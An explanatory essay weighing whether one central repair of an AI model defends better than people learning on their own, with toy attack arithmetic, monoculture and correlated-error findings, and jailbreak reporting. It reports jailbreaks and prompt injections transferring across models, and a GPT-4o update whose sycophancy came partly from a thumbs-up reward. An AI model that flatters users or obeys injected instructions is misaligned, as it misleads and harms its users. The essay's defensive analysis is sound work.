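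After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also drafted a way to rank jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use and how easily others could find them. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity.

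Companies still grade reports on their own models and decide how quickly to act, and outsiders can rarely see how long they take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to collect jailbreak reports, pass them to every affected company and publish repair times. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has played a similar role for ordinary software since 1988, coordinating fixes among companies. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, but it works only if AI companies choose to respond.

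In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic was not answering emails about ways around its safeguards. The researcher had described several of them in July with collaborators from CERT, and said one still worked. If so, that flaw went unrepaired for about five months after the researcher described it, though this is only one person's account.

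## Is one repair for everyone a stronger defense than each person learning alone?

One repair for everyone is the stronger defense if it arrives soon and stops later versions of the attack. If attackers can get around each repair within days, people may do better, as long as learning from one trick protects them against the next. Relying on one model also means that its flaws and any bad updates affect all of its users.

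### A million targets

This example, with invented numbers, compares a million people with a million copies of one AI model that each work for a different user. Attackers try the same trick 10,000 times a day on random members of each group, and it always works if the target is still vulnerable. A person who falls for the trick once is immune afterward. The copies learn nothing, but on day 20 the developer repairs all of them.

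After t days, the attackers have fooled about 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−t/100)) people. By day 20 that is about 181,000 people, compared with 200,000 successful attacks on the copies. But those attacks have also harmed only about 181,000 different users, because some were harmed more than once. So far, learning has only protected people from repeat losses.

After day 20 the trick no longer works on the copies, but people keep falling for it for the first time. The number of people fooled passes the copies' total of 200,000 on day 23, reaches 632,000 by day 100 and eventually reaches the full million. Central repair therefore leads to fewer successful attacks in the long run if it arrives within 100 days, which is how long 10,000 attacks a day take to reach a million. In general, the developer has to act before the attacks outnumber the targets, so at 100,000 attacks a day the deadline is day 10.

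The example overstates how well people learn, because it assumes that one loss teaches them for good. In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, 46% of the employees who failed once failed again. If a lesson worked only half the time, the average person would fall for the trick twice, and the developer would have 200 days to make the repair. But the example also leaves out the warnings people give each other. If each victim's warning protected four people who were still vulnerable, the total would stop at 200,000, the same as with a repair on day 20.

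### When attackers find a way around the repair

Attackers don't usually give up after a repair. Suppose each repair takes D days and stops only the version of the attack that prompted it, and attackers then need V days to find a new version. The copies are vulnerable D/(D + V) of the time, which is 80% if D = 20 and V = 5, but 10% if V = 180.

What a person learns from one attack may also fail to protect them against the next version. The table shows the number of successful attacks in the first year if attackers release new versions against both groups on the same dates.

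| | New version 5 days after each repair | New version 180 days after each repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, if a repair stops only the known version | 2.95 million | 400,000 |
| Copies, if a repair stops every version | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People, if a lesson covers only the known version | 3.24 million | 1.67 million |
| People, if a lesson covers every version | 974,000 | 974,000 |

People do better than the copies in the first year only if people's lessons generalize, the repairs to the copies don't, and attackers work fast. If attackers work slowly, the copies do better for more than two years, even with narrow repairs.

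Which case is realistic depends on the exploit. A person would probably generalize from one ring attack to the next better than KataGo did, but would probably not apply what they learned from fake emails about passwords to fake emails about vacation policy. A rule such as "never pay a tax bill with gift cards" covers many different stories, and it works equally well in a person's memory and in an agent's instructions.

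Each repair might also make the next attack harder to find. If V starts at five days and doubles with each repair, the copies are vulnerable for 33% of the first year and about 5% of the second. The time UK AISI took to jailbreak the best-defended models rose from minutes to hours, which gives some reason to expect this pattern. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, put the chance that nobody ever solves the problem at 35%. That estimate uses a lenient standard, under which the problem counts as solved even if attackers can briefly divert most of an AI system's resources, as long as this does no lasting damage and they eventually run out of exploits.

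### One flaw, many users

A monoculture is wide reliance on one system, so that a single flaw affects everyone who uses it. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region's crop if every field contains the same plant. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the word to Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread rapidly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Backup computers don't help against such a worm if they run the same software. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

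They also described how a repair can exist without protecting people. The patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, more than most home users could keep up with. Operators of critical systems often delayed installing patches because they regularly caused new faults. The developer of a hosted AI model can install a repair itself, an advantage over Windows in 2003, although business customers can stay on an old version for a while.

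A monoculture can do harm without any attacker. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm made its own ranking, it might spot someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had made their own rankings. The size of the harm is in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare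 there.

Copies of a model also lose the benefit of a second opinion. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies of the same model contributed only as much as about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). People get that benefit because those who see through a trick can warn the others.

### Do different models have different flaws?

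Spreading users across several models reduces the risk only if the models fail in different ways, and they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

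Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. That was only 17 problems, so the true rate could be quite different.

Models may fail together because some questions are hard, as people do. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the excess agreement reported in earlier studies disappeared after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. But it also showed that this adjustment can hide a real monoculture, because if every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the analysis treats the affected questions as hard. Whatever the cause, a backup model doesn't help if it fails on the same questions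 as the main one. Some pairs of models may have less overlap in their failures. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

Attacks carry over between models too, but mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model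 for others, which may have inflated these rates. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found the same pattern, with attacks on GPT-5 carrying over 82.5% of the time on average and attacks on DeepSeek-R1 39.1%. An attack that beats the best-defended model is therefore likely to work on many others, and a repair by one company leaves other companies' users exposed.

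Shared errors also weaken repairs that use one model to check another. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. If each model errs 30% of the time, choosing a checker from a different family lowers the chance of a shared error only from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving both models' error rates instead would lower it to 6.8%. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller, and it disappeared with another method of reading the models.

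### A bad update reaches everyone too

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

No attacker caused this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several training changes probably combined to produce it. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

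By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So a personality flaw spread to a huge number of conversations in about a day and was gone within a week. People's characters don't change that quickly, for better or worse, which makes their flaws harder to repair but also protects them from suddenly getting worse.

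More testing before release would catch more bad updates, but it would also delay repairs. In the example with a million copies, each extra day of testing allows another 10,000 successful attacks.

### Users whom the repair misses

A developer can't repair copies that it doesn't run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could withdraw, with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

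SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* shows how widely such copies have spread. Over 293 days, the security company and its partner Censys found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran open-weight models through the program Ollama and were open to the public internet. Many appeared only briefly, but a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The same three model families dominated throughout, and 48% of the computers used the same compression format. Nearly half advertised models that could use tools, for example to run code. The owners were often hard to identify, so a researcher who found a serious flaw would have trouble warning them.

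Copies like these can have the weaknesses of both defenses. They share their flaws with many other copies, but they don't learn as people do and get no automatic repairs. Suppose the repair on day 20 misses 10% of the million copies. Randomly aimed attacks still succeed 1,000 times a day, and the total reaches a million on day 820. If attackers work out which copies are unrepaired and aim only at those, it reaches a million on day 100. (Owners do have some advantages. They can modify their own copies without waiting for the developer, and no developer can force a bad update on them.)

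People can also miss out on repairs because their problem is too rare. A fake invoice might fool only one small company's agent because it imitates that company's main supplier. The developer may never hear of it. Even if the developer does, a new filter that wrongly blocked 0.01% of 100 million daily requests would disrupt 10,000 requests a day to protect one company. A saved note, or a clerk who remembers the supplier's real bank details, is a better defense here.

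Switching to another product doesn't always help these users. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes research that found every commercial system fails some of the same people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to screen job applicants, and about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the harm, since careful recruiters would also all reject some unsuitable applicants.

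Finally, a developer's interests can differ from its users'. A developer has good reason to repair an exploit that drives customers away or damages its reputation. But users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, which gave the company a commercial reason to release it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behavior clearly went against the company's published goals. OpenAI reversed the update once the problem was obvious, but subtler flattery that kept people coming back might have lasted much longer. Even a well-meaning developer can't suit every user with a single default personality, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes.

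Companies have even less incentive to fix jailbreaks, because the harm often falls on people who aren't their customers. That may help explain the wide gaps between companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Geer and colleagues saw a similar problem with Microsoft and wanted users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them. That would give the company that could prevent the harm a financial reason to do so.

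### People have central defenses too

Spam filters, banks' fraud checks, public warnings and laws protect people who have learned nothing about a particular trick. The example with a million targets left these out, so it compared copies that receive a perfect repair with people who receive no central help.

Suppose instead that both groups get the same filter on day 20 and attackers keep using the same trick.

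| Share of attempts the filter stops | Successful attacks on people in the first year | Successful attacks on copies in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 420,000 | 545,000 |
| 99% | 209,000 | 235,000 |

If people and copies of a frozen model have equally good filters, people are harder to exploit because they also learn. The copies can do better only if their central defense is better than the one people have.

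A shared repair is often the stronger defense, because the developer of a hosted model can check every request and also retrain the model itself. An email provider can filter messages but can't change how readers respond to the ones that get through. Some defenses protect both people and agents. A bank that holds a suspicious payment protects the account whether a person or an agent tried to send the money, and a user who checks an agent's work adds human experience to the developer's repairs. People usually have both a filter and some experience to protect them from email fraud, but they may have neither against a new phone scam. The user of a hosted agent at least has a developer who can repair the agent.
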